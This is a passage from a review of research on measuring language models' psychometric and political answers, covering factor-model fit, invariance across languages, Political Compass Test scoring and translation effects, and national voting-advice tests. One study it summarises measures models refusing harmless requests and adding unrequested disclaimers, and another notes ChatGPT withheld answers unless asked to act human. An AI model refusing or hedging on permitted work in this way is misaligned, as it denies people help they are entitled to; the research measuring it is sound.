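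In the main experiment, each model answered a 60-item questionnaire on five traits while playing 100 personas. In human data, the items form five fairly clean groups, and items with opposite meanings have loadings of opposite sign. None of the models reproduced this pattern. When all the items were included in the same factor model, the comparative fit index (CFI) was at most 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2, against a conventional minimum of 0.95.

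People did not meet that standard either, but their figure of 0.71 came from a different questionnaire. A more detailed statistical model, which splits each trait into three parts, gives a better comparison. Its CFI was 0.90 for people and at most 0.61 for any language model. When the researchers also modelled a general tendency to agree, the fit for people was acceptable or nearly so, but the calculation did not converge for any language model.

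Sühr and colleagues therefore could not run a multi-group test, which needs a factor model that fits each group. They also found that Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of a scale's reliability, reached 0.94 for Llama 2 even though the factor model fitted very poorly. An auditor who reported only alpha for a political questionnaire could miss a similarly poor fit, since a habit of agreeing can produce high correlations between items.

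### What 50 models have in common

A test can also start from the models' answers and look for whatever structure they have. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion, values and well-being. They assigned no persona and put each item in a separate request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for patterns in the resulting 50-by-45 table.

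The first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance between models, and the second for 12.0 percent. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty all correlated with the first component at more than 0.9, although they are meant to measure different things in people.

The component partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about having inner experiences. Models disagreed less about many such statements when asked to answer as a typical human, and a score built from the items with this pattern correlated with the component at 0.86. The component also partly reflects social desirability. This interpretation is incomplete, because six item properties judged by human raters explained only 22 percent of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component.

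The 47.1 percent also depends on the method, which uses only one score per questionnaire and so leaves out any further dimensions within each one. The figure therefore does not mean that one trait explains nearly half of all the answers.

Models from the same company could score far apart. On the component, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest in a set whose highest score was 8.05. This weakens the assumption that a developer's models are near-copies, but it does not show that they are independent, since models can differ greatly on one dimension and hardly at all on others.

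Although none of this is about politics, it suggests that differences between models on a political questionnaire's "economic" scale may partly reflect how willing each model is to state an opinion. A researcher who only adds up the PCT's economic items would not detect this.

### When resemblance to people is no better than chance

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared models with real respondents. In their data, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and job level, and asked the models to answer in Lithuanian as those people.

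To compare factor structures, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient. If an item has loading $a_j$ in the human data and $b_j$ in the model's data,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 \, \sum_j b_j^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two patterns are the same. But the value also tends to be high when all the loadings are positive and of similar size. If three items load at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one group, and at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in the other, the coefficient is 0.98 even though the items rank differently. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times and checked whether the real similarity was higher than the similarity with shuffled labels.

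| Questionnaire | Average similarity | Average after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest similarity in the table, but ten models did no better than chance on it. On work performance, every model that could be assessed passed, but seven models could not be assessed because they produced no usable factor solution. The models' answers also tended to be too coherent. They often merged aspects of work that the employees had treated as separate, and moved several constructs toward one overall evaluation.

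The researchers tried to add a formal invariance check but dropped it because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter scales. They compared languages for 30 of the profiles. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between Lithuanian and English, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. Across items, the two versions correlated at 0.89. The items therefore kept mostly the same order in both languages, but the average answers differed by more than noise can explain. The invariance check would have addressed whether these differences come from the items or from the persona's expressed attitudes.

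### Clean factors that do not predict behaviour

Contreras's study shows that models' answers can have a replicable structure if the questionnaire suits them. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, instead of borrowing a human test. The answers of 25 models yielded five factors. When Contreras split the runs into two halves, the factors matched closely, with congruence of at least 0.957. The split tests stability across runs of the same 25 models, so it is weaker evidence that new models would show the same factors. The strict factor model also fit poorly overall, with a CFI of 0.53.

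The factors were only weakly related to the models' behavior. Contreras collected 2,500 free-text answers from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between a model's questionnaire score and the human ratings was 0.09. The models that scored as most guarded on the questionnaire were not the ones that people found guarded. The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even this figure is uncertain.

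A political questionnaire could fail in the same way. Its items might form a clear economic dimension in English and French, with equal loadings and thresholds, while the scores still fail to predict how a model writes about taxes in either language. Invariance makes the scores comparable, but evidence from outside the questionnaire is needed to show whether they are worth comparing.

### Political answers on a common scale

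Very few studies apply latent-variable models to political answers. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 items on American economic and social politics. Their method first estimates how likely a language model is to avoid an item, then estimates its left-right position from the answers it does give, so a refusal doesn't count as a moderate opinion. They concluded that standard models often avoid taking sides, which earlier tests could misclassify as partisanship.

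To create variance, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to be liberal and, separately, to be conservative, and tested these versions alongside the two originals. This is a sensible way to find items that distinguish left-leaning from right-leaning models, but the main dimension in the data is probably the one the training introduced. Each of the six versions answered every item 105 times, which gives 630 rows. If runs of the same version correlate at 0.9, these rows are equivalent to only about seven independent respondents. All the items were in English.

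*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, is the closest work to a formal test across languages. It uses 260 World Values Survey items in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, with the survey's own wording from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3 answered each item 300 times in each language. Answers clustered more by language than by model.

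Han and Liu then put the answers on a common scale with a graded response model, in which higher positions are more conservative. Each item has the same loading and thresholds in every language, so they assume scalar invariance without testing it.

If the Chinese wording makes a conservative answer harder to choose on half of the items, the difference can only show up in the estimated positions. Every model will appear less conservative in Chinese, and the models will cluster by language, just as they would if they really expressed different views in the two languages.

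For most items, a model's raw answers had nearly the same distribution in each language, but a minority of items differed a great deal. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) can locate large differences in a few items, but not an even shift in all of them.

Four models are too few to estimate how well each item separates one model from another. The 300 runs measure each model's answers precisely, but they do not make up for the small number of models. The simplified Chinese version also omits some sensitive questions that the survey did not ask in mainland China, so the models' positions in that language rest on fewer items and depend more on the assumption of equal parameters.

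As of December 2026, there appears to be no published multi-group invariance test of a political questionnaire on language models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use the term "non-invariance" in their title but say that they did not run a full latent-variable test. They examine whether practical conclusions, such as the ranking of models, stay the same when the language changes. This is informative, but it cannot identify which items are responsible when the conclusions change.

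### A method from capability benchmarks

A lack of shared questions is often the obstacle to comparing human surveys. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) combines eleven waves from several survey programmes, but could not test invariance across programmes because no item appeared in all eleven waves. The most widely shared item, on whether to let immigrants in, appeared in eight. This is not the obstacle with language models, because a researcher can put every item to every model in every language, which no survey organisation can do with people.

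Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this advantage on tests of ability. They gave 102 models a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a set of general-knowledge questions in seven. For each language they estimated every item's difficulty, which corresponds to a threshold, and its discrimination, which corresponds to a loading. They then measured how similarly the items were ordered across languages, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no agreement. For the mathematics problems, the coefficient was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination.

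Loadings were therefore much less stable than thresholds. A separate check split the models into halves and found strong agreement within each language, so estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason. If political items behave similarly, metric invariance may fail before researchers compare thresholds.

Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, then compared the remaining items with their English versions. On average, 48.3 percent of the mathematics items and 31.8 percent of the general-knowledge items showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). The general-knowledge rate reached 69 percent in Swahili. These questions have correct answers and often involve just numbers and simple stories, so there is little reason to expect statements about taxes or abortion to translate better.

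Researchers could apply the procedure to a political questionnaire by replacing right and wrong answers with levels of agreement. A hundred models would be enough to attempt this, although many small models are closely related to one another. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results might not hold for the much larger models behind the main chatbots.

The choice of anchors is harder to transfer to political tests. If every item shifts by the same amount, the ranks don't change, and the method attributes the shift to the models. This is reasonable for mathematics, because models tend to be weaker in languages with less training data. In a political test, the shift could just as well come from models being more inclined to agree in that language.

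## The same questionnaire put to models in many languages

Several teams have given the Political Compass Test (PCT) to the same models in many languages. All of them found that scores change with the prompt language, but they disagree on how much and in which direction. In one study models tended to be most left-libertarian in English, while in another most of them were further left in French. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how the researchers translated the statements and collected the answers.

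| Study | Models | Languages | Wording of the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helwe and colleagues | 15 | 33 | Google Translate |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 7 | 14 | the PCT website's own versions |
| *Bias Beyond Borders* | 6 | 33 | mostly reused from Helwe and colleagues |
| *Navigating the digital spectrum* | 8 | 14 | one version per language |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 5 | 3 | official, machine-translated and reworded |

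### The scoring formula and its blind spots

The PCT's publisher keeps its scoring secret, so researchers reconstruct it by submitting answers to the website and studying the coordinates that come back. In the reconstruction that Levy Yeyati and colleagues use, the answer to item $q$ adds a weight $w_q$ to the economic total or a weight $v_q$ to the social total. The coordinates are

$$E = \frac{1}{8}\sum_q w_q + 0.38, \qquad S = \frac{1}{19.5}\sum_q v_q + 2.41$$

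GPT-3.5's economic weights summed to −48.25 in English, for a score of −48.25/8 + 0.38 = −5.65. In French they summed to −10, for a score of −0.87. The constant 0.38 cancels when the scores are subtracted, so the French score is 38.25/8, or 4.78 points, higher than the English one.

A few items can produce a gap of that size. *Navigating the digital spectrum* fitted its own reconstruction to random sets of answers and found that moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item and 0.47 for a social item. Four or five such changes on economic items would therefore account for GPT-3.5's whole French gap, and a single badly translated economic item can move a model by a full point.

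The formula also reacts to a general habit of agreeing. Agreement counts as left on nine of the 18 economic items and as right on the other nine, so on that axis the habit pulls a score toward the centre. The 43 social items are lopsided, with agreement pointing toward the authoritarian end on 31 and toward the libertarian end on 12. A model that gives the same answer to everything therefore lands near the economic centre but well away from the social one:

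| Answer to every statement | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.00 | −4.36 |
| Disagree | −0.25 | −2.41 |
| Agree | 0.38 | 2.41 |
| Strongly agree | 0.00 | 4.36 |

The first row comes from Helwe and colleagues. The other three are inferences from coordinates that recur in their results, and they fit the scoring, since the four points average almost exactly (0, 0), where random answers also lead. (*Navigating the digital spectrum* gives the first point the opposite sign. But most of the social items state traditional or authoritarian views, so disagreement ought to count as libertarian.)

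If many models land on one of these points in the same language, the test has probably failed in that language.

### Thirty-three languages through Google Translate

Helwe and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4o down to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries. They translated the statements, answer options and instructions with Google Translate. Before testing a model in a language, they had it translate an English sentence into that language and back, and they skipped the language for that model if the result differed too much from the original. They collected up to five valid answers to each statement and kept the most common one. A model failed the test in a language if it gave no valid answer to one or more of the statements. Each model completed the test in between 14 and 28 of the 33 languages.

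To compare the effects of language and nationality, they measured how far each model's results lay from its average position. When they kept the prompt in English and varied the assigned nationality, the average distance was 1.24 points. When they varied the language and assigned no nationality, it was 3.15 points, about two and a half times as far.

The results for individual languages make this ratio hard to trust. In Thai, every model that completed the test strongly disagreed with all 62 statements. Helwe and colleagues suggested that the translation might be at fault. Other languages have similar problems, although they describe Thai as the only case in which all the models behaved identically. All 14 models that completed the German test scored as authoritarian, between 2.4 and 4.7, and within 1.4 points of the economic centre. GPT-4o-mini scored (−5.25, −6.51) in English and (−0.25,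 4.41) in German, and the German result is almost exactly the score for strongly agreeing with every statement. In Polish, six models, including GPT-4o and the smallest Qwen, all scored (−0.25, −2.41). The smallest Gemma model scored exactly (0.38, 2.41) in Urdu, French, German, Indonesian and Korean.

These are very unlikely to be political positions. The translated answer options may have confused the models, or the program may have matched their replies to the wrong options. In languages without such signs, the scores were much more consistent. GPT-4o's results in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Bangla and Vietnamese were within about two points of one another on each axis. The average distance of 3.15 therefore mixes moderate variation in some languages with large jumps in others where the test probably failed. The nationality prompts were all in English and avoided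 this problem, so the ratio of 2.5 probably overstates how much more language matters than nationality.

The same problem weakens the finding that smaller models have a "more stable" ideology. A model that barely responds to the content of the statements will also barely respond to a change in the prompt.

*Bias Beyond Borders* reused these translations, describing them as human-translated and culturally adapted, although Helwe and colleagues report using Google Translate. It collected answers differently, by having the model give its view with a short justification and a classifier assign the response to one of the four answer categories. The score is the classifier's confidence multiplied by 10 for a strong answer or 5 for a moderate one. A strong answer classified with 50 percent confidence therefore gets the same score as a moderate answer classified with full confidence. If the classifier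 is less confident in Urdu than in German, the same opinions will score as milder in Urdu.

With this procedure, models answered more progressively in German than in the other European languages compared. Most of these models differed from those behind the earlier German results, but the contrast suggests that the answer format caused more of the trouble than the German statements did.

*Bias Beyond Borders* then tried to reduce the differences by aligning the models' internal representations in other languages with those in English. This approach assumes that the differences are a fault in the model. If they come from the translation or the classifier, the alignment could change a model's political leaning in a language where the model had no fault to correct.

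### Official translations and repeated prompts

Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families using the PCT website's own translations. They repeated the test with 11 wordings of the surrounding prompt, such as "State your opinion" and "What do you think about". Larger models were generally more left-libertarian, but less consistently in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian. The smaller Aya model scored as right-authoritarian in Turkish.

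Of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 languages, the number with a statistically significant difference on the social axis rose from 16 for the smallest Qwen model to 43 for the largest, and from 28 for the smaller Aya model to 53 for the larger. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop "more finely differentiated ideological representations across languages". But significance depends on how much a model's answers vary from prompt to prompt as well as on the size of the gap. If a larger model's answers vary less, smaller gaps will become significant. This would explain why the larger Aya model had the highest number of significant pairs of any model even though nearly all its languages formed a tight cluster.

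The 11 prompts also can't separate the effect of language from the effect of translation, because the statements in each language never change. If the Turkish version of a statement is harsher than the English one, it is equally harsh under every prompt. Repeating the test therefore makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the effect of the translation.

Missing answers are another problem. The smaller Llama model left an average of 29 of the 62 statements unanswered in Russian and 27 in Spanish. If a program omits these statements from the sum, the score moves toward the constants in the formula. A model that answered nothing would score (0.38, 2.41) and look mildly authoritarian.

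Results may also be noisier in languages with less training data. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found that most models were left-libertarian in the five languages it tested, but that results varied more in those languages than in English.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* dealt with the answer format more carefully. It tested eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other features for each experimental condition. It reversed the order of the options and labels in some prompts so that a preference for the first option, or for the letter A, would average out. It also read the model's probability for each answer instead of sampling an answer.

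Language was among the most influential features, and its effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. The most different languages are further apart than that. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, 14 languages will typically span about 1.7 points when the standard deviation is 0.5 and about 2.7 points when it is 0.8.

The study also told the models to adopt political personas, such as libertarian left or authoritarian right. The personas' scores varied by language, but their order usually stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that models apply one broadly shared set of political ideas in every language, while translation and other features of each language shift the scores a little. That's plausible, but the personas are so far apart that keeping their order is a very easy test. One Gemma model scored −7.42 on the economic axis as a Marxist and 6.94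 as a supporter of laissez-faire. A shift of a point or two can't reverse the order of personas 14 points apart, but it can easily reverse the order of two chatbots that differ by half a point. The study also used only one version of the statements per language, so it can't separate the effects of language from those of translation.

### Five models, three languages, four runs

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested fewer languages but examined each difference more thoroughly. They tested whether the differences persisted with a new translation, a rewording and a different questionnaire, and how they compared with random variation. They asked for a single number from 0 to 3 for each statement and ran the test four times in each language, with some randomness enabled. Of 3,720 planned answers, 3,711 were usable. When comparing two languages, they used only statements that the model had answered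 in both.

These are the average coordinates with the official translations:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | (−5.65, −3.87) | (−3.53, −3.23) | (−0.87, 0.31) |
| GPT-4o | (−5.68, −5.28) | (−5.75, −6.74) | (−6.62, −7.69) |
| GPT-5.2 | (−5.71, −6.09) | (−5.81, −6.67) | (−7.43, −6.92) |
| Qwen-2.5 | (−6.28, −6.03) | (−6.28, −6.44) | (−5.96, −6.65) |
| Mistral Large | (−4.87, −5.35) | (−6.59, −6.55) | (−6.18, −7.39) |

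Fourteen of the 15 results are in the left-libertarian quadrant, so the broad classification hardly depends on the language, but comparisons between models depend on it much more. An auditor working in English would conclude that OpenAI's models had barely moved on economics over three generations (−5.65, −5.68 and −5.71), while one working in French would report a move of more than six points to the left.

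The average size of the shifts is compatible with both impressions. On the economic axis, switching from English to Spanish changed a model's score by 0.80 points on average. That is only about a tenth of the range of scores in the whole experiment, but more than the average distance of 0.58 points between two models in English.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the statements to see whether a few of them were responsible for a shift. For the economic axis, they drew 18 statements at random from the 18 in the questionnaire, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They did this 10,000 times, recalculating the shift each time. If nearly all the results have the same sign, the shift does not depend on a handful of statements. They also measured how much each shift varied across the four runs.

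The two measures can disagree. GPT-3.5's economic shift between English and French passed both checks, because it was far larger than the variation between runs and its 95 percent resampling interval, 1.94 to 7.94, excluded zero. Mistral Large's shift of −1.31 was also large relative to its variation between runs (0.32), though its interval, −3.19 to 0.94, included zero. Mistral gave consistently different answers in French, but they moved it left on some economic statements and right on others. Its total shift therefore depends heavily on which statements the PCT includes, and more runs would not change that.

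There are 30 shifts in total, covering five models, two axes and three pairs of languages. In 13 of them, the resampling interval excluded zero at the 90 percent level or higher. (They aren't 13 independent findings, because the difference between Spanish and French follows from the other two.)

### Four reversed pairs

From left to right on the economic axis, the English order is Qwen-2.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large. The French order is GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Qwen-2.5 and GPT-3.5. Four of the ten pairs change order:

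| Pair | English gap | French gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large | −0.78 | 5.31 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 | 0.59 | −0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.56 | −1.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large | −1.41 | 0.22 |

Each gap is the first model's score minus the second's, so a change of sign means that the order reversed.

A shift common to all models could not do this. If French added the same amount $c$ to every score, the gap between models A and B would be

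$$(E_A + c) - (E_B + c) = E_A - E_B$$

which is the English gap. Stretching all the scores by the same positive factor would change the size of the gaps but not their signs. So if a reversal is real, French affected the two models differently.

Three of the four reversals involve near ties. Qwen's English economic score had a standard deviation of about 0.7 from run to run, so even the average of four runs is uncertain by about 0.35. Its English gaps with the two OpenAI models, 0.59 and 0.56, are therefore less than twice their margin of random error. The French gap of 0.22 between Qwen and Mistral is no larger than its margin of random error. Of the four reversed pairs, only GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large have a gap clearly greater than random error in both languages.

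Even that one reversal narrows the possible explanations. Suppose each model had one fixed economic position in every language, and a more right-wing position always made right-wing answers more likely. A poor French translation could then make some statements harder to agree with, but the models' average answers to each statement would stay in the same order, as would their average totals. The reversal therefore means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. GPT-3.5 or Mistral may express different economic views in French, they may use the answer options differently, or a single economic position may not describe their answers at all.

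### A second translation

Lerner and Yvon warn that machine translation can change a sentence's stance, which is a risk for several PCT statements. One says that same-sex couples in stable relationships "should not be excluded from the possibility of child adoption". If a translator drops the "not", a model with unchanged views will give the opposite answer. On an economic item, switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the coordinate by 0.75 to 1.38 points.

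Official translations also contain errors. Levy Yeyati and colleagues audited the Spanish version before looking at any answers and flagged ten of the 62 items for changes in meaning. These ten accounted for 17 percent of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22 percent on the social axis, not much more than the 16 percent that ten typical items would contribute. Removing them did not change the direction of any Spanish shift that had passed the resampling check.

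They then used DeepL, a machine translation service, to retranslate the English original into Spanish and French. The Spanish wording changed on 55 of the 62 items. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and stayed robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19 and no longer passed the resampling check. Six other shifts became robust.

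The rankings also changed slightly. Adding the new French shifts to the English scores again reverses four pairs of models in the economic ranking, three of them the same as before. Qwen and Mistral return to their English order, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which were only 0.03 points apart in English, swap places.

This is good evidence that the French and Spanish results don't come from one translator's choices. It is weaker evidence against translation problems in general, because two translators can run into the same difficulty. If French has no close equivalent for an English political term, every French version will differ from the original.

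### Rewording the statements

For the second check, DeepL translated each version of the questionnaire into German and back. This reworded 53 of the English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. The table compares the economic shifts from English under all three procedures. In the "reworded" columns, both languages use the new wording.

| Model | French, official | French, machine | French, reworded | Spanish, official | Spanish, machine | Spanish, reworded |
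|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

The French shifts keep their direction for every model except Qwen, though their size varies widely. The Spanish results are less stable. GPT-3.5's 2.13-point shift to the right disappears, and the other four models all have robust shifts to the left, where only Mistral had one before.

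The cause is probably the English version. GPT-3.5's shift fell by about 2.2 points in both Spanish and French, while the difference between its Spanish and French scores hardly changed, from −2.66 to −2.63. Either the Spanish and French scores both moved left by about the same amount, or the English score moved right. The second is more likely because Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that rewording moved four models' English economic scores right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. They caution that they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so the wording may not explain all of that movement.

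Models' sensitivity to rewording within one language therefore also affects comparisons between languages. Every "Spanish shift" is a difference between a Spanish score and an English score, and the English score can vary with wording just as the Spanish one can. For most of these models, rewording the English statements had about as much effect as translating them.

Rewording the statements by way of German may have changed what some of them mean. Researchers would need to check the reworded versions by hand to know how much of the shift in results came from changes in wording that kept the meaning intact.

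### A second questionnaire

For the last check, Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the PCT with another online quiz, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. Scores still differed between languages, but the pattern changed. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large scored further left economically in Spanish than in English, though only Mistral had also done so on the PCT's official version. GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right.

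An earlier paper by the same team, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), used the PCT in English and Spanish but averaged each model's scores over a neutral prompt and five Argentine political identities. GPT-3.5's English economic score was −2.77 instead of −5.65. GPT-3.5 was to the left of GPT-4o in English and to its right in Spanish, a reversal that doesn't occur with neutral prompts alone.

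Anyone claiming that Spanish makes a particular model more right-wing therefore needs to specify the questionnaire and the prompt. Large differences between languages may also appear only on some tests, since Weeber and colleagues found that models' opinions on voting-advice statements largely carried over between five Western languages.

### An operational test of comparability

Levy Yeyati and colleagues call their approach operational because it tests researchers' conclusions rather than estimating loadings or thresholds, which can't be done reliably with only five models. An operational test can show that scores are not comparable enough for a particular use, but it can't show that the items work the same way in each language. Qwen's economic shift between English and Spanish was exactly 0.00, but resampling its items gave values from −0.69 to 0.69. If Qwen had answered every statement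 the same way in both languages, every resampled value would also have been zero. Some of its answers moved left in Spanish and others moved right, and they happened to cancel on the PCT's items. A different selection of economic statements could have produced a shift in either direction.

### A change in the model or in the test

In French, GPT-3.5's scores shift from their English values toward those of a model that agrees with everything. They move 79 percent of the way on the economic axis and 67 percent on the social axis. Much of the shift could therefore come from a greater tendency to agree in French rather than a change in political behaviour.

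The economic items are balanced, so researchers could check this by scoring the two halves separately. A political shift toward the centre should appear in both halves, but a greater tendency to agree would move the score right only on the nine items where agreement counts as right.

This explanation does not fit GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 or Mistral Large. All three became more left-wing and more libertarian in French, moving further from the centre on both axes. They may agree and disagree with the same statements as in English but choose the "strongly" options more often, perhaps because the French labels sound less emphatic. Researchers could check this by scoring each answer only as agree or disagree. If the shift disappeared, it would have come from how the models used the scale. Otherwise, the rescored answers would show which statements the models had switched sides on.

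The wording of those statements could still be the cause. Researchers could give both versions to bilingual people and see whether they change sides too. They could also commission several independent French translations and compare the variation among them with the gap between French and English. It would also help to name the same country in both languages, for example by asking about the rich in France.

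If the shift survived all this, the most likely explanation would be that the model behaves differently across languages. The shift should then also appear outside the questionnaire. A model that is really further left on taxes in French should write more favourably about redistribution when a French-speaking user asks for an essay, with no answer options given.

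## Tests built on national elections, parliaments and referendums

The statement "The rich are too highly taxed" doesn't specify a country, even when translated into French. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking about a choice that one country faces. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used Swedish proposals such as "Owners of independent schools should be allowed to make profits". Every party in the Swedish parliament has a position on this specific dispute.

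A national test also has a human reference, because it compares the model with parties, members of parliament or voters who faced the same choice. In the Political Compass Test (PCT), by contrast, the publisher's formula sets the centre. The drawback of a national test is that it covers one country's issues, so a German test has no items on Swedish schools. If a model agrees with the Social Democrats on 60 percent of the items in both countries, the two figures describe different parties and different issues. Comparing them requires some way to link the two national tests.

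### German parties in German and English

The Wahl-O-Mat is the best-known German voting advice application. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) quotes one of its statements: "The EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes". Users can agree, disagree or stay neutral.

*Large Means Left* gave models the 38 statements from the 2025 federal election, in the original German and in an English version by native German speakers. It codes "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2. If $A_s$ is a party's answer to statement $s$ and $B_s$ is the model's,

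$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{38}\sum_{s=1}^{38}\left(1 - \frac{|A_s - B_s|}{2}\right)$$

Identical answers score 1, opposite answers 0, and a neutral answer paired with a definite one 0.5. To get a single left-right score, the researchers gave each party imaginary seats in proportion to its alignment and averaged the parties' positions in the chamber, from −1 for Die Linke to 1 for the AfD.

Every model came out left of centre, by an average of 13.5 percentage points in German and 15.0 in English. Changing the language moved a typical model 3.5 points left or right. That is small compared with the 50 points between neighbouring parties, and less than the difference between small models (9 points left of centre) and the largest ones (22).

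Even this small shift may not be political. The models gave more neutral answers in German, and a model that answered "neutral" to everything would align almost equally with every party. Its seats would be spread evenly and its score would be about zero. A left-leaning model can therefore look more centrist in German just by answering "neutral" more often. The researchers think the neutral answers reflect a political preference that depends on language, but the score can't show whether they do.

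The country and the parties stay the same, so the study supports comparing the two language versions for a German audience. The score has no meaning outside the Bundestag, and it can change when a party enters or leaves parliament even if the model's answers don't.

In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) used the same 38 statements and could sometimes get an answer from ChatGPT only by asking it to behave like a human. Those answers come partly from the role it was asked to play.

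### Five Western languages

Weeber and colleagues asked whether a multilingual model has one set of political opinions or a separate set for each language. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements have labels for eight policy issues, with from 16 statements on migration to 55 on the economy. Support counts as left-wing on four issues (environmental protection, the welfare state, a liberal society and an open foreign policy) and as right-wing on the other four (law and order, a liberal economy, restrictive public finances and restrictive migration).

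The researchers started with 15 models and varied the wording of the prompts. They collected 30 answers for each wording and reduced every answer to "agree" or "disagree". Six models passed at least half of the robustness tests on average: Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R and GPT-3.5. The researchers dropped the other nine so that general instability would not be mistaken for a difference between languages. Models were about as robust in the other four languages as in English.

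The models' overall left-right position in English did not differ significantly from their position in any other language. The main exception among individual issues was environmental protection, which models supported significantly more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When the researchers tested each model separately, only Command R, Aya and GPT-3.5 showed significant differences between languages, and only on the environment and the welfare state. The models didn't reproduce the differences between national publics found in opinion surveys.

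Similar answers in five languages could be a coincidence or the result of developers correcting each language separately. To test this, Weeber and colleagues retrained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 using only English party manifestos. Their method, direct preference optimisation, gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. They trained one version of each model to favour left-wing answers and another to favour right-wing ones. If a model's opinions in each language were independent, this training should have changed only its English answers.

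Answers shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages was on the welfare state, in the version of Llama trained toward right-wing positions. When the models summarized political issues without answer options, their summaries also shifted in the expected directions.

This result weakens one explanation for language gaps, that developers correct a model's English answers but not its French ones. In these two models, English training carried over to the other languages. The result is also the closest so far to an experimental check of metric invariance. If the training moved a single underlying position, equal movement in every language suggests that the scores respond equally to that position. But the evidence comes from only two small models and five languages that all have plenty of training data.

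### Why the Political Compass gave larger gaps

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found robust PCT shifts between English, Spanish and French, which are all among Weeber and colleagues' five languages. The similarity of the languages therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree, but it might explain part of the contrast with PCT results in Turkish, Persian or Urdu.

Screening out unstable models is a better explanation, because a model that changes its answer when the prompt is reworded will probably also change it when the statement is translated. But GPT-3.5 passed the screen, and it had by far the largest French gap on the PCT. It was also one of the three models with significant language differences here, so the studies partly agree on GPT-3.5.

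Concrete statements leave less room for interpretation and may narrow the gaps, but they don't guarantee stable answers. Two models gave very different answers in different languages to real Swiss referendum proposals, which are even more concrete.

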